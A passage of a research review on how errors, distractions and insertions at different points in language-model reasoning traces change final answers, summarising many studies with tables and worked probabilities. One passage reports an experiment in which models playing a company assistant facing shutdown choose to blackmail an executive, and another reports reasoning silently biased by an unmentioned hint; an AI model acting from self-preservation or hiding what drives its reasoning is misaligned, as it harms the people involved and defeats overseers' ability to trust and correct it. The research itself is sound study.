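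Some of the steps may not contain errors. The third stage relies on forced answers, which can be wrong because the reasoning is unfinished. Liao and colleagues provide human annotations for only two of the 53 steps. One contains a real mistake, subtracting two lengths that should be added. The other is about coloring the sides of a 2 × 2 grid of squares. The annotation marks the claim that each square has two shared and two unshared sides as a mistake, but the claim is true. The annotation also includes an objection to treating the line segments as nodes in a graph, which may be awkward but isn't wrong.

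The benchmark also lacks a comparison with correct first steps. Even correct steps from the 7B model might hurt a stronger model that has to continue from them. Inserting such steps, at a similar length, would show how much of the loss comes from the errors and how much from continuing another model's work.

### Beginnings of failed attempts

Realistic bad beginnings can also come from the model's own failures. *ParaThinker* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2025), which proposes reasoning along several paths in parallel, took prefixes of 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 tokens from wrong solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The solutions came from a DeepSeek distillation with 1.5 billion parameters, and the same model then continued from each prefix 16 times. Accuracy fell as the prefixes got longer.

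Wen and colleagues explain this with their "tunnel vision" hypothesis, which holds that the first tokens commit the model irreversibly to a line of thought, even a flawed one. But because of how they chose the prefixes, accuracy should fall with prefix length even if the model could still recover for most of the trace.

To see why, take a single problem, with value V_0 before the first step and V_t after t steps, and let s_t be the share of variance settled by then. A prefix with value V_t leads to failure with probability 1 − V_t, so prefixes with low values are overrepresented among failed traces. The average success rate of new rollouts from the prefixes of failed traces is

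E[V_t(1 − V_t)] / (1 − V_0) = V_0(1 − s_t)

Because s_t never falls and reaches 1 at the end, this success rate declines to zero for any model. The decline supports the tunnel vision hypothesis only if the rate approaches zero while most of the reasoning is still to come.

A control with prefixes from successful traces would help to measure this. By the same calculation, new rollouts from these prefixes would have an average success rate of V_0 + s_t(1 − V_0), which is exactly s_t higher than the rate from failed traces. In the earlier example with plans A and B, new rollouts would succeed 25.4% of the time from the first steps of failed traces and 72.5% of the time from those of successful traces, a difference of 47.1 points that matches the 47% share calculated before. If accuracy fell after successful prefixes too, something else in the experiment, such as a token limit, would have to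 be contributing to the decline.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, tested both wrong and right beginnings on the same 1.5B model, using 131 MATH500 questions. They also tested copies of the model that they had trained further. For each model and question, they took prefixes from one wrong and one right response by that model and sampled 32 continuations. The table shows accuracy in percent when the prefix was the first 30% of the response. The last column is the accuracy with successful prefixes minus the accuracy with failed prefixes.

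| Model | No prefix | Failed prefix | Successful prefix | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 32.0 |
| Trained on medium-difficulty questions | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 | 36.0 |
| Trained on failed prefixes with about 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 | 18.6 |
| Trained on failed prefixes cut at half length | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 | 15.6 |

For the original model, the first 30% of the trace determines roughly a third of the outcome. This is only an estimate, because the formula doesn't account for how the position of the 30% mark depends on the trace's final length. When the model continues from the first 30% of a failed attempt, it still succeeds 38% of the time, about three quarters as often as it does from scratch. A bad start is therefore a real handicap, but the model can often recover from it. Bad starts may do more damage on AIME problems, which are harder.

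The last two rows show that training can change how much the beginning matters. Kim and colleagues took questions that the model almost always solved, found a rare wrong attempt at each, and used reinforcement learning to train the model to reach the right answer from the beginning of that attempt. This cut the gap by about 40% to 50%. The trained models lost less accuracy after a bad beginning but also gained less from a good one. Training on ordinary questions of medium difficulty gave similar overall accuracy but made the model more sensitive to its beginning. So writing tokens in order doesn't fully explain the damage from a bad beginning.

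The beginning of a failed attempt may also contain no errors, since models often start by restating the question. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark the invalid paragraphs in traces from the same 1.5B model. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid were in the first 30% of the trace.

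That supports the idea that failures start early. But when Zhu and colleagues had the model continue from just before an error, they found at least one correct continuation for only "more than 20%" of the failed traces. In as many as 80%, the model kept failing even with the error removed. The marked mistake therefore can't fully explain those failures, and many of the questions may have been too hard for the model.

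In a few examples, a newer model was better able to recover from a wrong beginning. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) cut off failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at AIME 2026 problems at different points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. In the traces they show, the model still often succeeded when the cut came early, and its success rate dropped sharply only at later cuts. Part of that drop may come from their fixed token limit, which left fewer tokens to finish after a longer prefix.

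### Distractions and larger models

The most damaging insertions are often text the model would almost never write itself. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on math, science and coding questions. The inserted text was empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered question, or a complete but wrong attempt at the right question. In the worst case, the model lost 92% of its original accuracy.

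The complete wrong attempts can include a final answer, as the paper's example does, so some of the loss may again come from copying that answer. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after these attempts, or after complete solutions to the altered question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Even then, the models reached at most about half their normal accuracy.

Larger models did not handle short distractions better. When the inserted text was the first 10% of an unrelated solution, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70B model's failures and found that in 28 it had continued working on the unrelated problem. Yet the large models were nearly always right when asked directly whether such a text addressed the question, so a model that can recognize a bad beginning evidently won't always abandon it.

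Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, also found that stronger models were not always better at recovering. They tested 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, interrupting each model's reasoning with part of its solution to another question at several points, including the start. On math questions that every model normally solved in all eight attempts, average accuracy fell to 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B had the best math benchmark scores of the 15 but recovered 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised the recovery rates of two small models by 15 to 29 points.

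These distraction tests are useful for judging how a model will handle misleading text from a search tool or an attacker. They are less useful for understanding its ordinary mistakes, because a model rarely starts solving the wrong problem on its own. The tests also show that larger models don't always recover better. The larger models in *The Last Word Often Wins* were much better at resisting a wrong answer line, and the largest model on LaBoR showed no loss, but size didn't protect models from an unrelated opening.

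Closed models generally don't allow insertions of this kind, so Liao and colleagues put the faulty first step in the user's message and told the model to treat it as its own. They tried this with o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the results did not match those from the open-weight models. Liao and colleagues advise against using this format to measure self-correction, since a model may treat the text as part of the question or as a distraction.

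Jeon and colleagues give a good reason to take that warning seriously. Inserting an instruction to try a different approach into a model's own reasoning hardly changed its success rate, but giving the same instruction in a new user message raised it substantially. A closed model might therefore recover easily from a mistake in a user's message and still be misled by the same mistake in its own reasoning. The largest model that had text inserted into its reasoning in these tests is Qwen3-235B-A22B, from 2025, so it is unclear how well the strongest current models recover from a bad start.

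## How the effect of a change depends on where it is made

Errors at the beginning, middle or end of a reasoning trace can all lower a model's accuracy. To find out whether the beginning matters more, researchers have to make the same kind of change at several points in a trace and compare the results. In these experiments, early changes tend to lower accuracy somewhat more, though part of the difference may come from how researchers choose and restart the traces. When only one step is wrong, most models recover wherever that step is.

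### Two kinds of decay

The influence of a change can decay in two senses. A change can affect the final answer less the later it is made in the trace, which researchers measure by making it at successively later points. The effect of a single change can also fade over the steps that follow, which researchers measure by tracking how long it stays visible, for instance in sentences that object to it or reuse its numbers.

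A change that disturbs the reasoning text only briefly can still alter the final answer. A model may correct a wrong step at once and carry on, so that the disturbance lasts three sentences and the answer is unaffected. Or it may use a wrong number without correcting it, in which case the text soon reads like ordinary algebra but leads to a wrong answer. A brief disturbance is therefore a good sign only if the model fixed the mistake before moving on.

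### Why early errors could do more harm or less

A model has more steps in which to catch an early error than a late one. Suppose a chain has 20 steps, and each step after an error has a 0.1 probability of catching it. An error at step 2 is followed by 18 steps, so it survives with probability 0.9^18, or 15%. An error at step 18 is followed by only two, so it survives 81% of the time. If recovery were the only factor, late errors would therefore do more harm.

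On the other hand, more of the reasoning depends on an early step than on a late one. Misreading the question at step 2 can spoil every later calculation, while a slip at step 18 may spoil only a final check. But this effect must be strong to outweigh the model's chance to recover from an early error. In this example, even if the answer always depended on step 2, it would have to depend on step 18 less than 19% of the time for the early error to do more harm.

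It is also doubtful that the chance of catching an error stays at 0.1 at every step, since a model may be most likely to notice an error right after writing it. If it could catch errors only within the next five steps, an error made at any point up to step 15 would survive 59% of the time, and position would hardly matter until near the end. How much position matters (the first kind of decay) would then depend on how quickly the model's reaction to an error fades (the second kind).

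Another reason late errors may be easier to catch is that more correct steps come before them and contradict them. A change near the end could also be harmless simply because the model's answer is often already fixed by then.

### Seven changes at five positions

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran the broadest test of how a change's position matters. They used nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and kept only problems that every model had solved: 600 from mathematics olympiads, 231 in science and 326 in logic. They counted each paragraph as a step and cut each model's own correct reasoning trace at the step nearest 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length. They then made one of seven changes and sampled eight continuations from the same model.

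- *Harmless changes*: a different model writes a correct next step, or rewords all the reasoning so far.
- *Noise*: random characters make up a third of the last step, or a paragraph from Wikipedia replaces it.
- *Misleading changes*: the trace gains a wrong next step or a made-up mathematical fact, or its last step gives way to the opening sentence of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

A model counted as having recovered on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were right. By that measure, recovery was nearly complete in most cases, in all three subjects. Early changes reduced recovery more than late ones. Larger models generally recovered better, and the 1.5B model was clearly the worst.

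This measure can hide moderate damage. A model that gets each continuation right 80% of the time will still get at least five of eight right on 94% of problems. But the share of correct continuations was also high after a wrong step. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a wrong step at the 30% mark of the logic traces, eight of the nine models were right in 94% to 99.8% of continuations. After five wrong steps, each separated from the next by a paragraph of the model's own reasoning, the same eight were right in 85% to 99%. The ninth, the 1.5B model, fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five.

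The finding that early changes hurt more needs a control. Because all the original traces were correct, a model that restarts from an early point will fail more often than one that restarts later, even if nothing has changed. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time, the earlier formula for prefixes of successful traces implies that new continuations from an unaltered prefix succeed 82% of the time where 10% of the variance is settled and 98% where 90% is. A change with no effect would therefore appear to lower the success rate by 16 points more at the earlier point.

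The correct step written by another model is a rough control for the effect of restarting early. Von Recum and colleagues report similar recovery on the mathematics problems after every change except rewording, whether the change was harmless or misleading. This suggests that a good part of the position effect comes from restarting early rather than from the errors themselves. The effect of restarting should be small for the strongest models, which solve these problems almost every time.

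Rewording lowered accuracy most consistently, although GPT-5.1 judged 92% to 98% of the reworded traces it checked to be equivalent to the originals. Von Recum and colleagues attribute the drop to lost expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces question the preceding reasoning, compared with about 8% in the model's continuation after a rewording. Rewording is of little use for studying the effect of position, though, because later rewordings replace more of the trace, from a tenth at the 10% mark to nearly all of it at the 90% mark.

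In another test, models continued each other's traces after a change at the 30% mark. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's traces and 99% when it continued its own. The 1.5B model recovered on 67% with QwQ-32B's traces and 65% with its own. Recovery depended far more on which model finished the trace than on which model started it, at least when the start was mostly correct. This suggests that little of a strong model's loss on LaBoR comes merely from continuing a weaker model's work.

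### How quickly a disturbance fades

To measure the second kind of decay, von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. Doubt rose sharply right after the change, most of all after noise and misleading text, and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. For example, when a Wikipedia passage about slavery interrupted an algebra problem, one model wrote that the passage was unrelated to the two-digit number in the problem, then continued solving it.

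Doubt also returns to normal when a model has accepted an error, so the five-sentence figure doesn't by itself show that the model recovered. Since most continuations ended correctly, the models had probably repaired or ignored most of the changes by then. Doubt was only slightly more common in traces that ended correctly than in those that didn't.

An influence can also last through a whole trace without any sentence revealing it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a 14B distilled DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they chose a trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and had the model continue from longer and longer pieces of that trace.

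The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had chosen traces that ended in that answer. But the gradual rise supports their view that the hint biased many small choices during the reasoning. One of these choices was whether to reconsider, as the models wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they had seen the hint.

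### What prompting for doubt gains, and what recovery costs

If doubt helps models recover, prompting them to doubt might help them recover more often. Von Recum and colleagues repeated the logic experiment with the word "Wait" added right after each change. The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, in the share of problems on which the nine models recovered.

| Change | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
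|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated opening sentence | 20.5 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Rewording | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Random characters | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Made-up fact | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Wrong step | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Correct step from another model | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

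The average gain from "Wait" was three times as large at the 10% mark as at the 90% mark, but most of that difference comes from the unrelated sentence. After an unrelated sentence at the 10% mark, the gain on the logic problems was 20.5 points, so the models must have failed on at least 20.5% of those problems without "Wait". After a wrong step, "Wait" added less than a point at every position, and most models were already recovering from that change almost every time.

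The gains also varied between models of the same size. Across all seven changes at the 10% mark, "Wait" added an average of 10.9 points for EXAONE-Deep-32B but only 0.3 for QwQ-32B.

Recovery also takes extra tokens. Not counting the inserted text, a wrong step made the traces of eight models 9% to 32% longer than the originals, or 16% on average. A Wikipedia paragraph made them 53% to 167% longer in seven models and 665% longer in the 1.5B model. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote nearly five times as much after a wrong step, but it did the same after a correct one, so the increase isn't due to recovering from errors.

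Phi-4-reasoning-plus also inflates the averages by position. On average, a wrong step adds 41% to the length at the 10% mark and 68% at the 90% mark. A harmless correct step also adds more at the later mark, 49% compared with 35%, so at least some of the increase is unrelated to errors. The averages show no sign that late errors take less reasoning to repair.

Letting a model repair a single wrong step makes its trace 16% longer, while a second attempt would take about as much compute as the first. Repair therefore makes sense on problems that the model can usually solve. This conclusion doesn't extend to problems that it usually fails, because the experiment left them out.

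### How often an error reaches the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how often errors at different positions in a solution spread to the final answer. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-following model that writes short step-by-step solutions but isn't a specialized reasoning model. They took 7,691 of its correct solutions to math problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and harder reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH). They changed one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The changes included a wrong number, a reversed conclusion and a confident statement of a wrong answer.

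The model ended with a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases after an early change, 27.4% after one in the middle and 22.5% after a late one. Similarly, errors reached the answer 41.0% of the time when at least nine steps remained, compared with 19.7% when one or two did. If only the model's ability to recover mattered, earlier changes would do less harm, because they leave more steps in which to catch the error.

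After late changes, the model more often continued with correct reasoning without mentioning the change (53.9% of cases, compared with 37.2% after early changes). A judge model labeled fewer cases as open corrections (23.6%, compared with 29.3%), so these corrections don't explain the better results for late changes. The split between the two categories is unreliable because it depends heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions, but the count of wrong answers doesn't depend on that wording.

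#### The remaining-steps confound

A change made later in a solution has fewer steps after it, so the steady decline could be due to the change's position or to the number of steps left. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two by comparing only cases with three or four steps left. The early, middle and late figures were then 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, which show no steady decline.

This comparison introduces a problem of its own, because position and remaining steps together determine the length of the solution. With three or four steps left, the whole solution has about four or five steps if the change came a quarter of the way through, but 12 to 16 if it came three quarters of the way through. The early and late groups therefore contain different kinds of questions. In the late group, errors reached the answer 38.1% of the time on BBH and 4.8% on GSM8K, so the mix of questions matters a great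 deal. (Jia and Mu attribute the high late figure to short solutions, but by this arithmetic they should be long.)

Question difficulty shouldn't explain the overall decline, because Jia and Mu tried each change at all three positions in each solution. The questions are therefore largely the same at every position. But no experiment can move a change later in a given solution without leaving fewer steps after it.

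Restarting early is a problem here too. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so it would have repeated its correct solution if nothing had changed. Once a change makes it depart from that solution, it has to redo the remaining work, and an early change leaves more work in which it can make mistakes. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from new mistakes that have little to do with the inserted one.

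Jia and Mu checked whether the continuations with wrong answers reused words that appeared only in the altered step. Those continuations reused 3.8% of such words on MMLU and 1.7% on BBH. These rates were low, but higher than the 1.9% and 0.8% for continuations that ignored the change. Inserting a harmless rewording at the same points would show how many failures come from the interruption alone.

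#### Difficulty matters more than position

The share of errors that reached the answer was 3.9% on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BBH. It varied more between these benchmarks (37 points) than between early and late positions (11 points). The kind of error doesn't explain the differences between benchmarks. The same five kinds of misleading statement did 12 to 24 points more damage on BBH than on MMLU, and changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on a set of multistep arithmetic problems, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. Within MMLU, the share ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for the global facts category.

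Jia and Mu report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains, but that model compares difficulty with the kind of change and doesn't include position. Their automatic scoring also marked some correct BBH answers as wrong. In a small random sample, human annotators put the BBH figure at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. The human annotators' figure was still higher than the 15% for MMLU and 0% for GSM8K.

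Difficulty probably matters because it determines whether the model can get the answer without the altered step. A model that can easily redo an addition is little affected when the written sum is wrong, but on a problem near the limit of its ability it may have no other way to reach the answer. This also helps explain the near-complete recovery in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, where the problems were easy for the larger models because even a 1.5B model had solved all of them.

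Jia and Mu found much lower rates, between 2.7% and 16.8%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and suggest that its training encourages it to check its work. But for this model they altered steps in the solution it wrote after its reasoning section, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle the same errors while reasoning.

### Why changing one step seldom matters

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) changed single sentences in the math reasoning of five open-weight models and left the rest unchanged. They deleted the sentence, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced the model's internal activations for it with averages from other contexts. The vast majority of these changes had no meaningful effect on whether the model could then answer correctly. The researchers attribute this to redundancy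 in the reasoning.

One example in the paper is a problem about a boy saving for a bicycle. The model adds up his birthday money and gets $100. In the next sentences it writes that he "already has $100" and subtracts this from the price. Deleting the first statement of the total does no harm because the total appears again soon after.

Most sentences could be removed together. Nikankin and colleagues first cut each trace to the shortest beginning from which the model could usually answer correctly. They then removed as many sentences as they could without losing that ability or making the text too unlikely for the model. On average, 18% to 31% of the sentences remained, depending on the model and the benchmark. The predictions of a classifier trained to identify the important sentences correlated only weakly with how early a sentence came.

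This experiment measures something narrower than Jia and Mu's. The later sentences stay in place, and they already contain whatever the early sentence led to. For example, the choice of coordinates in a geometry problem might determine the next two pages, but deleting the sentence that states it would not change the answer, because the later algebra already uses those coordinates. A low effect therefore shows only that the model no longer needs the sentence to answer; the trace might still have gone differently if the model had never written it.

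Regenerating everything after the deletion avoids this problem, but the model may write the same idea again. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They remove the sentence, sample a new continuation, and find the sentence in it that is closest in meaning to the one removed. If it is close enough, they resample from that point. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears.

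Macar and colleagues tested this on a decision rather than a math problem. Four open-weight models played a company's AI assistant that was about to be shut down and could blackmail the executive responsible. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Plans were harder to remove, but removing them had a larger effect. When the researchers resampled only once, all kinds of sentences had seemed about equally important.

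Deleting an idea early in a model's reasoning may only postpone it, because the model has more text left in which to reintroduce it. Simple deletion tests therefore probably understate the importance of early steps more than that of late ones.

### Models that reason in hidden vectors

The steepest decline by position comes from a model that doesn't write its reasoning in words. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer model to reason through six hidden vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written steps. In the simplest task, the model receives three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃. It has to compute s₂ = x₁x₂ + 1 and then the answer, s₃ = s₂x₃ + 1, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 50.

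Liang and Pan replaced the model's internal state at one position with its state from another problem that had the same x₃ but a different s₂. The swap changed the answer mainly when it was made at the marker that opens the reasoning or at the first two hidden vectors, and the effect quickly disappeared at later positions.

Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a related test, in which they changed x₂, which normally makes the answer wrong, and then restored the correct state at a single position. This recovered the right answer in up to 100% of cases at the opening marker, about 80% at the first vector, about 70% at the second and none at the later ones.

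Liang and Pan could still read s₂ from all six vectors, so the later ones had not lost the information. They also found that the part of the model that produces the answer can get s₂ from several of the early vectors. Changing one later vector probably has no effect because earlier positions already hold the correct value, much as deleting the first mention of $100 has no effect when a second remains.

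Where a change matters depends on when the model uses the information, so early positions don't matter more for every input. Because the model uses x₃ only at the end, correcting an error in x₃ had no effect at any of the six vectors but fully restored the answer at the answer position.

An early error in this task can also disappear without the model detecting it. Suppose s₂ should be 7 but the model computes 12, and x₃ is 10. The correct calculation gives 71 and the faulty one 121, but both leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. If the divisor were a prime number such as 53, different values of s₂ would always give different answers unless x₃ was zero, so the error would carry through to the answer. Errors in written reasoning can disappear in a similar way, for instance when a slightly wrong length still leads to the right conclusion about which side of a triangle is longest.

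This result shows that influence can decline sharply with position because of where a model stores and uses information, without any self-correction. The model is small and the task artificial, so the result can't show how quickly influence fades in a large model that writes thousands of words.

### Why wrong openings did more damage

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer in 94% of continuations on logic problems after one wrong step 30% of the way through its own trace. When Liao and colleagues gave the same model a math solution with an altered answer, it was right only 28.5% of the time. The two tests used different kinds of problems, but they also gave the model different text to work from, its own partial trace in the first and a supplied solution in the second.

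Von Recum and colleagues kept the model's own correct reasoning up to the point of the change, even when they made the change only 10% of the way through. Liao and colleagues supplied the whole text and ended it with the wrong answer, which the model may simply have copied.

The length of the insertion probably matters too. Even a single unrelated sentence was the change after which "Wait" helped most, especially early on. Models lost far more accuracy to unrelated reasoning in tests that inserted longer passages. A longer passage gives the model more unrelated material to continue from and makes it less likely to return to the original question.

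The choice of problems also affects the results. Von Recum and colleagues used problems that every model had solved, while LaBoR selected wrong first steps in a way that favored questions models often fail. Errors are much more likely to spread on harder problems, so a wrong step should do more damage on LaBoR's questions even if the step itself is no worse.

A model may have more trouble recovering from its own mistakes than from inserted ones. In their blackmail experiments, Macar and colleagues found that sentences they wrote or took from elsewhere had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had produced at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The contrast may be weaker in mathematics, where handwritten sentences changed what the model wrote next more often than its own sentences did.

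If the contrast holds there, inserting another model's wrong step would underestimate the damage from natural errors. Kim and colleagues had a 1.5B model continue from its own failed attempts, which contained errors it had already missed. The model solved those problems only about half the time even from scratch. Near-complete recovery from one inserted error on an easier problem is therefore weak evidence that a model will recover from a bad start of its own.

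## Which early tokens and sentences carry the influence

A reasoning trace often opens with choices, such as which quantity to compute first or which method to try. Early changes might do more damage than later ones because they alter these choices, or because all later steps build on the opening. If the first explanation is right, extra compute should go to such choices wherever they occur, and much of the opening needs no special attention. Experiments on single tokens and sentences mostly support the first explanation.

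### Where a weak and a strong model disagree

Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, looked for such choices by comparing two models token by token. One was Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small base model (one without later training in reasoning). The other was Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. The base model wrote solutions to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, and at every token the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave to each possible next token. Their disagreement score at token t is the cross-entropy

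s_t = −Σ p_b(y) log p_r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens y, p_b is the base model's probability and p_r is the reasoning model's. The score is high when the base model favors tokens to which the reasoning model gives a low probability.

Most of the disagreement falls on very few tokens. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the disagreement is spread evenly across tokens and 1 when it all falls on one, averaged 0.936. Shen and colleagues plotted the positions of the 1% of tokens with the highest scores in each response. These tokens were most common about 5% of the way through, and by about 20% they were hardly more common than if they were placed at random.

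Planning words were also more common among the highest-scoring tokens. The researchers counted words such as "first", "so", "let" and "wait" as planning, counted numbers and mathematical symbols as execution, and left out everything else. Planning words made up 1.9% of the classified tokens overall but 14.1% of those with the highest scores.

Some of the early peak may have little to do with planning. The 8B model opens with phrases like "Okay, let's try to figure out", while in one example the base model opens by stating an answer, so the two may disagree early on only because their styles differ. In the same example, the base model eventually repeats itself indefinitely. If many responses do this, any real reasoning will take up only a small share of the text, at the start.

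High-scoring tokens also overlapped strongly with those where the base model was most uncertain, partly because the score includes that uncertainty. The score is a cross-entropy, which is the sum of the base model's entropy (its own uncertainty) and a term for how far the two models differ. If both models give the same two tokens a probability of 50% each, the score is 0.69 even though the models agree perfectly. That is higher than the thresholds of about 0.47 and 0.24 that Shen and colleagues calibrated on GSM8K for deciding where to intervene.

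### Letting the stronger model write single tokens

To test whether these tokens affect the answer, Shen and colleagues let the 8B model write some of them. They first ran the base model on 500 GSM8K training questions and set a threshold that only the top 3% or 5% of scores exceeded. During the test, the base model wrote every token except where the score was above the threshold and well above the average of the previous 64 scores. The 8B model wrote those tokens.

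The table gives averages over the six benchmarks, in percent. Each model answered every problem eight times, and the last column shows how often at least one of the eight was right.

| Tokens the 8B model wrote | Share of tokens | Accuracy | At least one of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.0 | 36.0 |
| High-disagreement tokens | about 4 | 29.1 | 61.4 |
| High-disagreement tokens | about 13 | 52.4 | 80.0 |
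| Tokens where the base model was uncertain | about 8 | 65.8 | 87.2 |
| Tokens at random positions | 25 | 26.4 | 55.2 |
| The beginning of the response | 25 | 25.7 | 58.4 |
| All | 100 | 78.1 | 87.3 |

Replacing about 4% of the tokens more than doubled the base model's accuracy, and replacing about 13% quadrupled it to 52.4%. Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode, a model of the same size with reasoning training, scored 43.4%. At the 13% level, 152 of 400 problems went from no right answers in eight attempts to at least one, and only three went from at least one to none.

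A simpler rule that used only the base model's uncertainty reached 65.8% with about 8% of the tokens, the best result for so few. The 8B model's predictions therefore weren't needed to find the places where help was useful. This rule also takes less compute, because the disagreement score requires running both models at every token.

The method also worked with a pair of 8B Llama models, but it had to replace more tokens. Accuracy rose from 4.6% to 12.0% with about 3% of the tokens replaced, and to 55.4% with about 20% replaced.

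### Replacing the whole beginning

Shen and colleagues tested whether the important tokens come early by having the stronger 8B model write the first 25% of its full response and letting the base model finish. Accuracy was 25.7%, no better than the 26.4% from replacing the same share of tokens at random positions. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens, at points of high disagreement, gave higher accuracy than either method.

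Replacing tokens at the beginning worked slightly better than replacing them at random positions in some comparisons. With 10% of the tokens replaced, accuracy was 20.9% for the beginning and 17.7% for random positions, and with 20% it was 23.3% and 21.4%. The chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts was 2 to 4 points higher for the beginning at every budget tested. But these differences are small compared with the gain from choosing the right tokens.

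This is evidence against giving the beginning extra compute just because it comes first. Much of an opening restates the question or does routine work, and replacing those tokens uses the budget without changing the approach. Even after a good opening, the weaker model still has to make every later decision without help.

The result doesn't rule out early pruning, which chooses among a model's own openings instead of having a stronger model write one. It may also understate how much a good opening helps a more capable model, because the base model had no training in long reasoning and may have struggled to continue the 8B model's work.

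The comparison also changes two things at once, because replacing tokens at points of disagreement both targets particular decisions and spreads the replacements over the whole response. Shen and colleagues conclude that only the high-disagreement tokens within the early part determine the course of the reasoning. To show this, they would have to replace only those tokens and let the base model generate the rest.

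### Helping only with the earliest decisions

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training left the model's probabilities almost unchanged at more than 98% of tokens with a recipe called SimpleRL, and at more than 83% with another called DAPO. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, but individual responses had large changes throughout.

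The team let the original model write and took a token from the trained model wherever the two models differed enough, up to a maximum number per response. With a low maximum, the trained model supplied tokens only at the earliest of these points, and the original model wrote the rest alone. On AIME 2024, the first few tokens already raised accuracy, which then rose steadily with the maximum. The original model scored 8%. Reaching the SimpleRL model's 25% took an average of 38 changed tokens per response, or about 4% of the total, and reaching the DAPO model's 44% took 280.

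Early decisions alone therefore provide only part of the gain. The reverse experiment is consistent with this. Accuracy fell steadily as the team put more of the original model's tokens into the SimpleRL model's responses, and about 29 tokens per response were enough to bring it from 25.5% back to about 8%. The team suggests that the first few tokens matter because a small change can send the reasoning down a different path, not necessarily because early tokens are special.

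Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, so reading a trace may not reveal which tokens were decisive. *R2R* (2025), which splits the writing between a small and a large model, deals with this by continuing the text from where the two models differ and checking whether the reasoning diverges meaningfully. The large model takes over only when it does.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar pattern on MATH500. In four pairs of original and trained models, the trained model chose a different token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and its choice ranked about second on average in the original model's predictions. Substituting the trained model's choices at these positions reproduced its accuracy exactly. This was expected, because without random sampling, a model corrected at every difference writes essentially the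 same text as the trained model. A more informative test used the trained model's choice only where the original model was uncertain. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one pair, came close in another, and substantially improved on the original model in the other two.

### Measuring a sentence by resampling it

A single token such as "Alternatively" matters because of the idea it introduces, so sentences may be a more natural unit to study. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much each sentence in a trace changes the final answer. The study used a 14B distilled DeepSeek model and 10 competition problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences.

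For each sentence S, they measured what they call its counterfactual importance:

1. They sampled 100 rollouts from just after S and recorded the final answers.
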